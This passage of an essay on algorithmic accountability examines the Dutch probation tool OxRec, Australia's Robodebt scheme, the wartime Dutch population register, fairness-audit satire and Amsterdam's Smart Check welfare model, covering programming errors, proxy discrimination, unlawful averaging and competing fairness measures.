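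The inspectorate stated that it had not investigated in which cases the risk category was actually wrong. Its press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), nevertheless put the share of recommendations with a misjudged risk at about a quarter. Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". In the parliamentary exchange *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), the MP's question referred to a quarter of cases, while the state secretary for justice answered with 21 per cent for general and 6 per cent for violent reoffending.

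"Wrong" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a score differed from the one OxRec's developers intended or that it mispredicted what a person went on to do. The inspectors checked only for the first. Even a correctly installed OxRec with an AUC of 0.68 would misrank about a third of pairs in which one person reoffended and the other did not.

A more important complication for the question of joining technical and ethical requirements is that the 21 per cent figure combines programming errors with the effect of a decision not to discriminate. The developers' version includes two characteristics that the Dutch service had left out, one of which is migration background. The government's formal response, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), attributed the whole figure to implementation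 defects.

### Removing migration background without retraining

The Swedish model used migration background as a predictor. The Dutch service dropped this predictor because treating suspects differently on the basis of ethnicity would violate the first article of the Dutch constitution. The calculation still needed a number in its place, so the developers gave everyone 30.75 per cent of the parameter, matching the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background.

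The original model adds the parameter, m, to the total of a person with a migration background and nothing to anyone else's. The Dutch version adds 0.3075m to everyone's total. This treats people equally, but compared with the original model, the totals are off by about 0.69m for people with a migration background and by about 0.31m in the other direction for everyone else.

The inspectorate objects that this method suits estimates for a whole population but causes errors for individuals. It argues that the service should have had the model retrained by recalculating all the parameters from Dutch data. The parameters depend on one another, so removing one characteristic changes the right values for the others.

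This is correct about accuracy, but retraining could make the model less fair. If developers retrain a model without migration background, any characteristic that correlates with it, such as the neighbourhood score, can take over part of its weight. The Swedish parameters had less of this problem because the developers had calculated them with migration background in the model. For this reason, the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor recommended a similar method in 2011, in which developers estimate the model with the protected characteristic included and then give everyone its average value. An engineer who followed the inspectorate's advice could therefore improve the AUC but also make the neighbourhood score a stronger proxy for ethnicity.

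Severe mental illness was dropped from the model because the Dutch data did not record it. The software assumes that nobody has such an illness, and officers have no way to enter one. Since severe mental illness raises the score in the original model, people with psychosis receive estimates that are too low. This omission was not needed to meet any value requirement, and better records could fix it. Restoring migration background would also bring the estimates closer to the original model, but it would make the tool unconstitutional. The simulation counts both omissions as the same kind of error.

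### The warning about neighbourhoods in 2020

OxRec may still have treated ethnic groups differently after the question about migration background was dropped. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, argued in the journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* that the neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity, because people with a migration background make up a large share of residents in some neighbourhoods.

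The probation service replied that the Dutch version had no question about ethnicity. The responsible minister told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status, not by race or origin. Neither reply addresses Van Dijck's objection, which concerned indirect discrimination. The service also said the score had minimal impact, changing the result by 0 to 2 per cent on average.

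The service concluded that there was no discrimination, so it took no steps to prevent, measure or reduce it. According to Dutch News, its director, Jessica Westerik, said in 2026 that the service had taken the warning "very seriously", but that there had been enough scientific evidence to consider neighbourhood and income relevant.

The inspectorate applied a framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that requires more than relevance. The institute regards both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An organisation may use such a variable only if the variable substantially improves the tool, there is no reasonable alternative, the benefits outweigh the harm, and the organisation continuously monitors quality. The probation service had never compared OxRec with and without the two variables. Its 2020 defence that they had minimal impact now counted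 against it, because such variables can hardly improve the tool substantially. The inspectorate concluded that the law prohibited the use of OxRec in its existing form.

The technical and ethical requirements depend on each other here. To justify the neighbourhood score legally, the service would have to show that it improves the estimates, which it cannot do for software that applies the wrong formula. A lawyer assessing the proxies therefore needs the engineer's findings first. But correcting the formulas and the drug parameter would still leave neighbourhood and income in the calculation, and they would raise the same questions about discrimination.

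### Seven years without anyone noticing

The developers had published OxRec's formulas and parameters, so the inspectors could check the code against a written specification. Transparency is usually listed as an ethical requirement, but here it helped expose a technical failure. Publication alone was not enough, because outside researchers could not read the service's code, and the service, which had both the code and the formulas, did not test its software adequately. Officers saw the result without the parameters behind it, so they could not tell which answers had contributed most.

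Human control did not catch the errors either. Officers could depart from OxRec if they gave reasons, and they were told in training material that the tool did not replace their judgement. But a training podcast compared their unaided judgement to tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who disagreed with OxRec could check whether the score was only a point or two from the next category and adjust their judgement accordingly. In the simulation, the service's version was off by about five points on average for general reoffending, so a difference of one or two points meant very little.

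The officers' final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78 per cent of cases. This does not show that they copied it, because nobody knows how often they would have agreed anyway. Of the five officers the inspectors interviewed, some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and could decide doubtful cases, while others stressed that they still had to justify the whole assessment and could depart from OxRec's result. OxRec's users could not do the checking of outputs that Schmitz and Bryson expect of responsible people, because the only way to find a particular person's correct risk is through a calculation like the one being checked.

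No one was in charge of the tool either. Knowledge about algorithms was scattered across the three organisations, staff advised on maintenance as questions came up, and the organisations' directors made the decisions. European privacy law required a data protection impact assessment for each of the risk tools because they profile people. The service had done one for its advisory work as a whole but left out the algorithms. The impact assessment field in the Algorithm Register was still empty in December 2025.

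### How the inspection does on the three tests

In a single investigation, the inspectors found the swapped formulas, the unsuitable data, the proxies and the missing privacy assessment. They examined the tool's purpose less thoroughly. They considered whether EU law prohibits a tool like OxRec and concluded that it is a permitted but high-risk AI system, although the probation service had denied that it was AI. Otherwise, they took it as given that probation officers should predict reoffending.

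The inspectorate reported on each theme separately, so outsiders can also tell from the published findings what kind of failure occurred. For example, it examined three other tools, which officers use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. It found no defects in their code, but two had no known validation on Dutch offenders. It therefore concluded that the service did not use these tools in a "demonstrably" responsible way, whereas it called the use of OxRec simply not responsible. Most of this detail is missing from the verdicts, and readers who knew only the 21 per cent figure would mistake a constitutional choice for a programming error.

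The case only partly passes the third test, whether a named party with the power to change things has to act. The inspectorate addressed its recommendations to the board of the three probation organisations and asked for a progress report every six months. It thought the logical course was to repair the defects quickly or else suspend the tool, but said it had not studied how a suspension would affect the service's work. The board can have the code repaired, but a minister had defended the neighbourhood score in parliament, so the decision to keep it was not the board's alone. Because nobody in particular had been responsible for maintaining OxRec, the board could also accept every criticism without any individual having to explain the swapped formulas.

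### Do ethics debates assume that systems work?

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argue that debates about AI ethics and policy usually assume that systems do what their makers claim, and focus on whether the results are fair or desirable. Yet many deployed systems do not work, and cause harm for that reason. The paper distinguishes tasks that no system could perform, engineering mistakes, failures that emerge after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims about a product. It proposes demanding evidence that a system works before discussing its benefits, partly because consumer protection and product liability laws already cover products that don't work.

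The events of 2020 fit this argument well. A professor, the probation service and a minister disagreed about a variable that, by the service's own account, changed the result by 0 to 2 per cent. At the time, the software had its two main formulas swapped, and nothing in the public exchange suggests that any of the three suspected it.

However, the argument has limits, because a perfectly working OxRec would still use neighbourhood and income, and Van Dijck's objection did not depend on any malfunction. Earlier concerns about discriminatory variables also helped to uncover the engineering failure. They were among the reasons the inspectorate investigated, and its inspectors then found the swapped formulas. If the Netherlands had sent complaints about discrimination to one office and software checks to another, the defects might well have lasted longer.

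### The pause

The inspectorate informed the probation organisations of its first findings in July 2025. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. State Secretary Van Bruggen told parliament that the service could not have paused it earlier because so many officers first needed new working arrangements. At the usual rate, officers would have completed OxRec about 25,000 times in the seven months before the pause.

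The ministry mentioned other adjustments to the software but did not specify them. If the programmers corrected the swap but still counted people detained for less than six months as not detained, the correction would have switched those people to the wrong formula in autumn 2025, while switching everyone else to the right one.

Nobody knows whether the errors changed anyone's sentence. The ministry considers this impossible to establish, because probation advice always rests on human judgement that nobody can reconstruct afterwards. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the MP asked whether the courts had demonstrably punished anyone too harshly because of an algorithm, and the state secretary knew of no concrete cases. That is weak reassurance, because the government also maintains that such cases are impossible to identify.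 Westerik could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but she thought it very unlikely.

The inspectorate pointed out that the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018, so the answers that officers entered presumably still exist. The service could run them through the corrected software to see who had received the wrong category. This would replace the 21 per cent with a figure based on actual cases, and the service could review the advice on anyone still in prison or under supervision. It would not show what an officer would have advised or a judge would have decided given the correct category.

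During the pause, officers continue to assess the risk of reoffending, but a colleague rather than OxRec checks their work. They still use the three tools for sexual offences. The service has commissioned the missing privacy assessment for OxRec and must verify all the software before restarting it. It will also investigate the neighbourhood and income variables. Van Bruggen agreed that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic, and said the service would remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions between people. The government wants OxRec back in use once all the improvements are in place, and promised parliament a progress report for autumn 2026.

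## Australia's Robodebt: a system that carried out an unlawful policy

Unlike the Dutch probation service's software, which departed from its published formulas, Australia's Robodebt scheme did most of its damage by following the rule officials had written for it. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid social security benefits, and demanded the money back. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

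Robodebt used no machine learning, and its central calculation was a division anyone could do by hand. The policy of treating averaged income as proof of a debt was unlawful, although recovering genuine overpayments was lawful.

### A year's pay divided by 26

Australian benefit recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight falls as earnings rise, so people who lose work get help when they need it. But employers gave the tax office only a total for the year or for a period of employment. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared the two sets of figures for years. Its compliance officers reviewed the most suspicious mismatches, about 20,000 files a year, and asked employers for details if a recipient could not explain the difference. Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission into the scheme, describes this practice in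 the overview of her report, reprinted as the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Robodebt removed most of the human work. The department wrote to people whose figures did not match and asked them to explain the difference online. If someone did not reply, or the department did not accept their explanation, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had named, often a whole financial year. Wherever this average exceeded what a recipient could earn without losing benefit, the software calculated an overpayment. The department could then add a 10 per cent penalty and take the money from current benefits or a tax refund.

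In a simplified example with round numbers, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no other income. She has earned $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight over the year. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight. The first $100 of earnings does not affect it, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
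|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $5,850, and the penalty raises it to $6,435. She reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Under the same rules, a man who is on benefits all year, earns $200 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and reports none of it is overpaid by $650. His average income is $100 a fortnight, which does not affect the benefit, so the calculation shows no debt. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits do not.

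### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer had to find evidence that a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the department presented recipients with a figure, and they had to disprove it. Some figures concerned wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had closed or would not help. The department also left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online.

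Many people never responded to the department's letters, which often went to old addresses. In 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so the department could have foreseen that averaging would become the normal method. People who did log on and truthfully confirmed their annual earnings were not warned that the software would then average them. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online version of the scheme.

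This arrangement both caused errors and hid them. If a recipient's silence counts as confirmation, the department cannot tell whether the debt is correct or nobody opened the letter. AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) called the government "completely wrong in law" for reversing the burden of proof, and criticised it for spending two years avoiding any public explanation of its legal position.

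### The legal advice

Government lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the legislation required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015, officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, in a briefing that the proposal would need new legislation. By early March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal in which they wrote that no legislation was needed and that the method of assessing income would stay the same. They did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

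The department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, and by Christmas newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services obtained a new in-house opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", but the opinion cited no statute or court decision. Officials gave the Ombudsman this opinion but not the one from 2014. When he pressed them, they handed over the earlier advice and falsely said that the scheme had since changed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately captured the legislative requirements, and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

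Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman reported, tribunal member and law professor Terry Carney issued the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission counted 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging, according to a minister's remarks in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The tribunal accepted averaging in 114 others, but The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that those decisions did not consider the relevant law.

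When the Department of Human Services lost a case, it corrected that case and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's upper tier, which publishes its decisions. The lower tier did not publish its decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn that the government kept losing. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz also concluded in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the opinion finalised or acted on it.

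In 2019, Federal Court challenges by two recipients, Masterton and Amato, finally forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, confirmed that September that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government settled Amato's case, accepted a court declaration to the same effect, and in November stopped raising debts solely from averaged income.

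### Compensation and the officials

In 2020 the government agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the outstanding debts. Victims then received about $112 million under a settlement approved in 2021. After the royal commission made public thousands of documents about what officials knew, two victims sought to reopen that settlement. This led to the settlement Beach approved in June 2026, which requires the government to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

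About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Those who do not want an individual assessment can take a fixed payment of $1,750 or $1,000, depending mainly on whether the government had collected money they did not owe. Services Australia expects these payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

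The new claim was for misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew or did not care that they were acting unlawfully and would probably cause harm. The parties settled, so no court decided whether any of the five officials concerned had done this.

The royal commission had separately referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Morrison, who had since served as prime minister. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate in June 2024, then opened an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026 it found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six and cleared the others, according to its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary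 at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

Neither will be prosecuted on the basis of that investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's power to compel answers helped establish what had happened, but the law prevents prosecutors from using the admissions that the two made to its investigators. The Commission concluded that the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

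The royal commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew that the proposal relied on averaging and did not ask why legislation was no longer said to be needed. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the anti-corruption body blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. These findings are compatible, since a minister can neglect a duty without being corrupt. They leave nobody facing a formal penalty for the decision to proceed without legislation. Several forums, in Bovens' sense, questioned officials and passed judgement on them, but the main financial consequence fell on taxpayers.

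### Did the software work?

The averaging part of Robodebt was reliable. Given $26,000 and 26 fortnights, it would return $1,000 every time. The specification was clear and the software followed it. But the method's validity was very poor, because a year's average does not measure what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

The system also had technical faults. The royal commission found that it sometimes deleted income people had already declared, counted earnings twice when employers' names did not match, and treated certain allowances wrongly. The website occasionally stopped working. These faults added to the harm, but without them the system would still have charged the woman in the example $6,435. In January 2017 the department paused the online system to make improvements, then resumed averaging with it, so the improvements helped an unlawful scheme continue.

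Andrews, who uses Robodebt as an example of the devastation automated government can cause, prefers fixed rules to machine learning because the same inputs always give the same output. Robodebt's rules were already consistent, if anything too consistent, and the royal commission described them as extremely rigid. Andrews's demand that an agency be able to trace every decision to its legal authority is more useful here, because anyone who had tried to do this for an averaged debt would have found no provision that authorised it.

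In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina argues that the failure was human rather than the machine's, because people gave it decisions beyond its abilities. She is right that the failure was human, but dividing by 26 was well within the machine's abilities. A more capable machine would have produced the same unlawful debts if officials had given it the same instruction.

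### Which test would have stopped it?

| Test | Likely result | Who could have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: does the software follow its rules? | Finds the deleted and duplicated earnings, passes the averaging | The department's programmers or consultants |
| Validity: does averaged income match real fortnightly income? | Fails | The department, using files that officers had checked with employers |
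| Fairness: are errors equally common in different groups? | Depends on the groups | The department, or an auditor with access to its data |
| Legality: does the statute allow a debt on this evidence? | Fails | Government lawyers, the tribunal, the courts |

The department could easily have tested whether income averaging produced accurate debts. Officers had reviewed thousands of files a year by hand, so it could have averaged the incomes in a few hundred of them and compared the resulting debts with the ones officers had established. The department put the scheme into full operation without properly evaluating even the pilot.

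The result of a fairness test depends on how the tester defines fairness. Income averaging does the most harm to people with irregular work. If such work is equally common among men and women, comparing error rates by sex will reveal no problem, even if many debts are false. The scheme would have immediately failed a broader test of whether it is reasonable to demand five-year-old payslips and charge a penalty to someone who never received the letter. The Australian Council of Social Service raised essentially these objections with the human services minister in December 2016, but as a charity it had no power to stop the scheme.

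Legality was the one test that officials did carry out, and they repeatedly did so, mostly reaching the correct conclusion that the scheme was unlawful. The scheme still ran for almost five years because those who received this conclusion could leave it out of a Cabinet document, withhold it from the Ombudsman or confine it to one recipient's case. Adding legality to a checklist would have changed little if the same officials had filled it in.

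The royal commission defined a trustworthy automated system as "ethical, lawful and technically robust", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. This definition closely follows the EU's 2019 formula, but the commission's recommendations treat legality separately. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed a body to audit automated decisions for their technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability, and did not list legality among its tasks. Such a body could have audited Robodebt without checking whether it complied with the statute. To address legality, the commission wanted Cabinet proposals to include legal advice on whether legislation was needed, and a tribunal to publish its significant first-tier social security decisions.

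This division is defensible because it sends the legal question to ministers before they approve a policy, when it is easiest to stop. It also directly addresses the two ways officials had hidden the answer. Carney is less confident about the reforms as a whole. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that they protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes.

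### Accurate records under German occupation

Robodebt's debts were inaccurate as well as unlawful, so the case leaves open whether a strict enough accuracy test would protect people from a bad policy. In the far graver case of the Dutch population register, accuracy gave no protection.

In the 1930s, the civil servant Jacob Lentz helped build one of Europe's most complete systems of population records in the Netherlands. Municipalities kept a card for every resident that recorded their religion, among other details. After the German invasion in 1940, the occupiers ordered Jews to register, and about 160,000 people did, including some 20,000 whom the Germans classed as partly Jewish. Officials used the records to compile lists, and Lentz designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. The Germans and their collaborators murdered about 102,000 of the roughly 140,000 people they classed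 as fully Jewish.

In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), William Seltzer and Margo Anderson put the Jewish death rate at 73 per cent in the Netherlands, 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France, and regard the registration system as one reason for the difference. Historians are careful about how much registration explains. In *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006), Marnix Croes points to large differences in survival within the country, which a national system cannot explain by itself, and gives weight to how hard the local German police hunted for people in hiding. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the three countries, stress how the occupiers organised the deportations and how late large-scale hiding began.

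The point about robustness holds even if the register's contribution was modest. A technical reviewer would normally praise the register's completeness, backup copies and resistance to forgery, but each of these made it more dangerous. Members of the Dutch resistance understood this when they set fire to the Amsterdam register in March 1943.

The case also shows a limit of the legality test, a test that would have been decisive for Robodebt. The occupiers issued decrees that authorised what they did, so a lawyer who consulted only those decrees would have approved the registration. To object, the lawyer would have needed a standard that the occupiers had not written, such as international law or basic rights.

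### A murderous system that passes its audit

Keyes, Hutson and Durbin's *A Mulching Proposal* (2019) makes a related point as satire, in the manner of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*. A fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, responds to an ageing population and shrinking farmland by grinding elderly people into a nutritious slurry. It starts with volunteers and pays their families. When too few come forward, it automates the selection. The system finds people with few social connections and uses computer vision to pick out those who look older than 60.

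In the paper, reviewers then assess the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, the three themes that dominated research on responsible algorithms at the time. They find that some demographic groups are more likely to be chosen and propose a correction. They also arrange for the victims to receive an explanation and a chance to challenge their selection. The system still kills people for food after these changes, although it is fairer, more accountable and more transparent.

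The satire shows that once reviewers define fairness as an equal chance of selection, they can satisfy it by spreading a harm more evenly. Their version of accountability is just as limited, since a victim can dispute whether the system applied its criteria correctly, but not whether anyone should be mulched. Someone who works on fairness could correctly object that nobody believes these three checks are sufficient, and that any serious idea of fairness rules out murder, but the satire is making a narrower point about how reviewers define these terms.

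Consulting more people does not necessarily help. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), a sequel, satirizes pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems reflect the values of many different groups. It introduces a language model that chooses victims according to the values of the society using it, so it might select elderly people for mulching in one society and immigrants in another. Participants have a say in who goes into the machine, but only after the decision to have one has been made.

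### Asking who set the objective

Ragnedda and Ruiu proposed in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (August 2026) that auditors examine that earlier decision. Their main example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had it predict future costs, which are easy to measure, as a stand-in for medical need. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

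The algorithm could pass a conventional fairness check, because patients of both races with the same score went on to cost about the same. It predicted cost accurately, but cost was the wrong measure of need. Ragnedda and Ruiu write that a closer measure would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. In the original study, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019, the 46.5 per cent comes from a simulation in which Black and white patients with the same score were made equally sick. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic illness instead of cost, the Black share of its highest-risk group nearly doubled, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent, a smaller gain than in the simulation.

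Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit of an important system to answer four questions:

- Who defined the problem, what alternatives did they consider, and which proxies did they choose?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who gets the benefits, and who bears the errors and the extra work?
- Who can contest a decision and obtain a remedy?

They would add these to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews, without creating a new regulator. They warn that otherwise an organisation can turn a political choice into a technical target, have an auditor check the target, and present the result to the public with the auditor's authority. They call this "bias laundering". Ministers did something similar with the Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt, although officials had also deceived the Ombudsman.

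The audit questions about the problem and the costs work well for Robodebt. An auditor would have had to name averaged annual income as the proxy for fortnightly income, and would have seen that the government planned to save money by making recipients do the work of compliance officers. The question about contesting decisions is too weak, because an auditor could have reported that a remedy existed. Recipients could go to a tribunal, and hundreds of them won there. The audit should also ask whether the agency changes the system after it loses such cases.

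State auditors can object to the whole proposal on the grounds that they have no mandate to judge policy. Britain's National Audit Act 1983, for example, allows the auditor-general to examine how economically and effectively departments use their resources, but not to question the merits of their policy objectives. There is a good democratic reason for this limit, since voters can remove a minister who wants to be a "welfare cop", as Morrison described himself, but not an auditor who thinks welfare policy is too harsh. An auditor who condemned lawful policies would also soon seem to side with the opposition, which would give departments an excuse to ignore the technical findings too.

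Much of the power test requires only facts, though the reply is strong against a test that lets auditors veto objectives. Auditors can establish from records who chose the target, which alternatives they rejected and what legal authority they relied on. They can judge the health algorithm against its users' own aim of finding patients who needed extra care, and using cost as the target falls short of that aim whatever the auditor thinks of health policy. Auditors still could not veto a policy that was lawful, accurate and cruel. Parliament and the voters decide whether to keep such a policy.

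Robodebt bypassed parliament on this question. An auditor could have reported in 2015 that averaging needed new legislation without taking a position on how generous benefits should be. Ministers would then have had to drop the scheme or ask parliament to change retrospectively the terms on which people had received benefits years earlier. Holmes thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition in parliament and among the public.

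## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a welfare algorithm built to satisfy both kinds of requirement

Officials in Amsterdam were far more careful than those who ran Robodebt. From 2019 they developed Smart Check, a machine-learning system for choosing which welfare applications the city should investigate further. They tested it for errors and bias and consulted welfare recipients. They ran it on real applications in 2023 and then abandoned it.

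The city also let outsiders examine the system. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, asked for the code and documents in January 2023 and received them immediately. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned only totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, this was probably the first arrangement of its kind. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story through the people who built the system and those who opposed it.

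### What the city wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes, sometimes unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

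Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer cases, find problems in a larger share of them, and treat vulnerable groups more fairly than its caseworkers did. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since recipients have to repay any money they were not entitled to. The city projected that the system would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

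After several Dutch scandals over benefit algorithms, the designers chose a model that people could understand. The model, an "explainable boosting machine", adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a caseworker can see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised the score, a breakdown that OxRec's users did not have. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can be proxies for ethnicity.

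The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment, among others. According to the entry, after the algorithm flags an application, one employee checks whether it needs investigating, a second investigates, and a third decides on the benefit. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

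### Learning from past investigations

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city says it consulted, warned that such records carry historical biases. If investigators had wrongly found fault with one ethnic group more often, the model would learn to flag that group more often. Removing nationality from the inputs does not prevent this, because assets or address history can act as proxies for it. The city admitted that the training labels, "investigation-worthy" or not, depended partly on subjective interpretation.

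The records were also unrepresentative. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they screened. Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 cases of which half need investigating, it flags 300 correctly and 100 wrongly, so three in four flags are right. If only 70 of the 1,000 need investigating, the same model flags 42 correctly and 186 wrongly, so fewer than one in five flags are right.

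### Measuring wrongful flags

A wrongful flag is one that leads investigators to an application with nothing in it that warranted an investigation. Amsterdam chose to compare groups by the share of all their applicants who received one:

wrongful-flag rate = wrongly flagged applicants ÷ all applicants in the group

The city reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that every group should bear equally. It could have chosen other measures of fairness. The table below converts the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model into people per 1,000 applicants in each group.

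| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Nothing to investigate, flagged or not | 530 | 403 |
| **Wrongful-flag rate (the city's measure)** | **14%** | **18%** |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 40% | 33% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. The gap was much larger among applicants who filled in the form correctly, with 26 per cent of Dutch applicants flagged and 44 per cent of non-Dutch applicants. Among flagged applicants, however, the Dutch were more likely to have been flagged wrongly.

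Bias can be reduced on one definition without increasing it on another, contrary to what Lighthouse Reports writes. The city could have degraded the model for non-Dutch applicants until it flagged 346 per 1,000, 137 of them wrongly, as it did for Dutch applicants. The gaps in wrongful flags and in the share of flags that are wrong would vanish, and the chance of a flag for a non-Dutch person with nothing to investigate would fall from 44 to 34 per cent. Every gap in the table would shrink, but for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants the model would find only 209 cases that needed investigating, instead of 353. An imperfect model cannot be equal on every measure when the groups really differ in how often an investigation is warranted, so someone still has to choose which inequality to accept, and whether to accept a worse model to reduce inequality.

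### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Specialists re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The analysts also tested their caseworkers the same way, which few organisations do before automating a task. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

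To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique called reweighting. An example with invented numbers shows the usual method. Among 100 past cases, 50 involve Western applicants, 20 of whom were labelled "investigation-worthy", and 50 involve non-Western applicants, 30 of whom were. Half of all the cases have the label, so if nationality made no difference, each group would have 25 labelled cases. The analysts therefore count each labelled Western case 25/20 = 1.25 times and each labelled non-Western case 25/30 ≈ 0.83 times, and swap the two weights for cases without the label. In the weighted data, both groups have the same share of labelled cases.

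Reweighting leaves wrong labels uncorrected. If an investigator wrongly found fault with a migrant's application in 2018, the case keeps that label and gets a smaller weight. The method also requires sensitive information, such as nationality, that the designers had kept out of the model.

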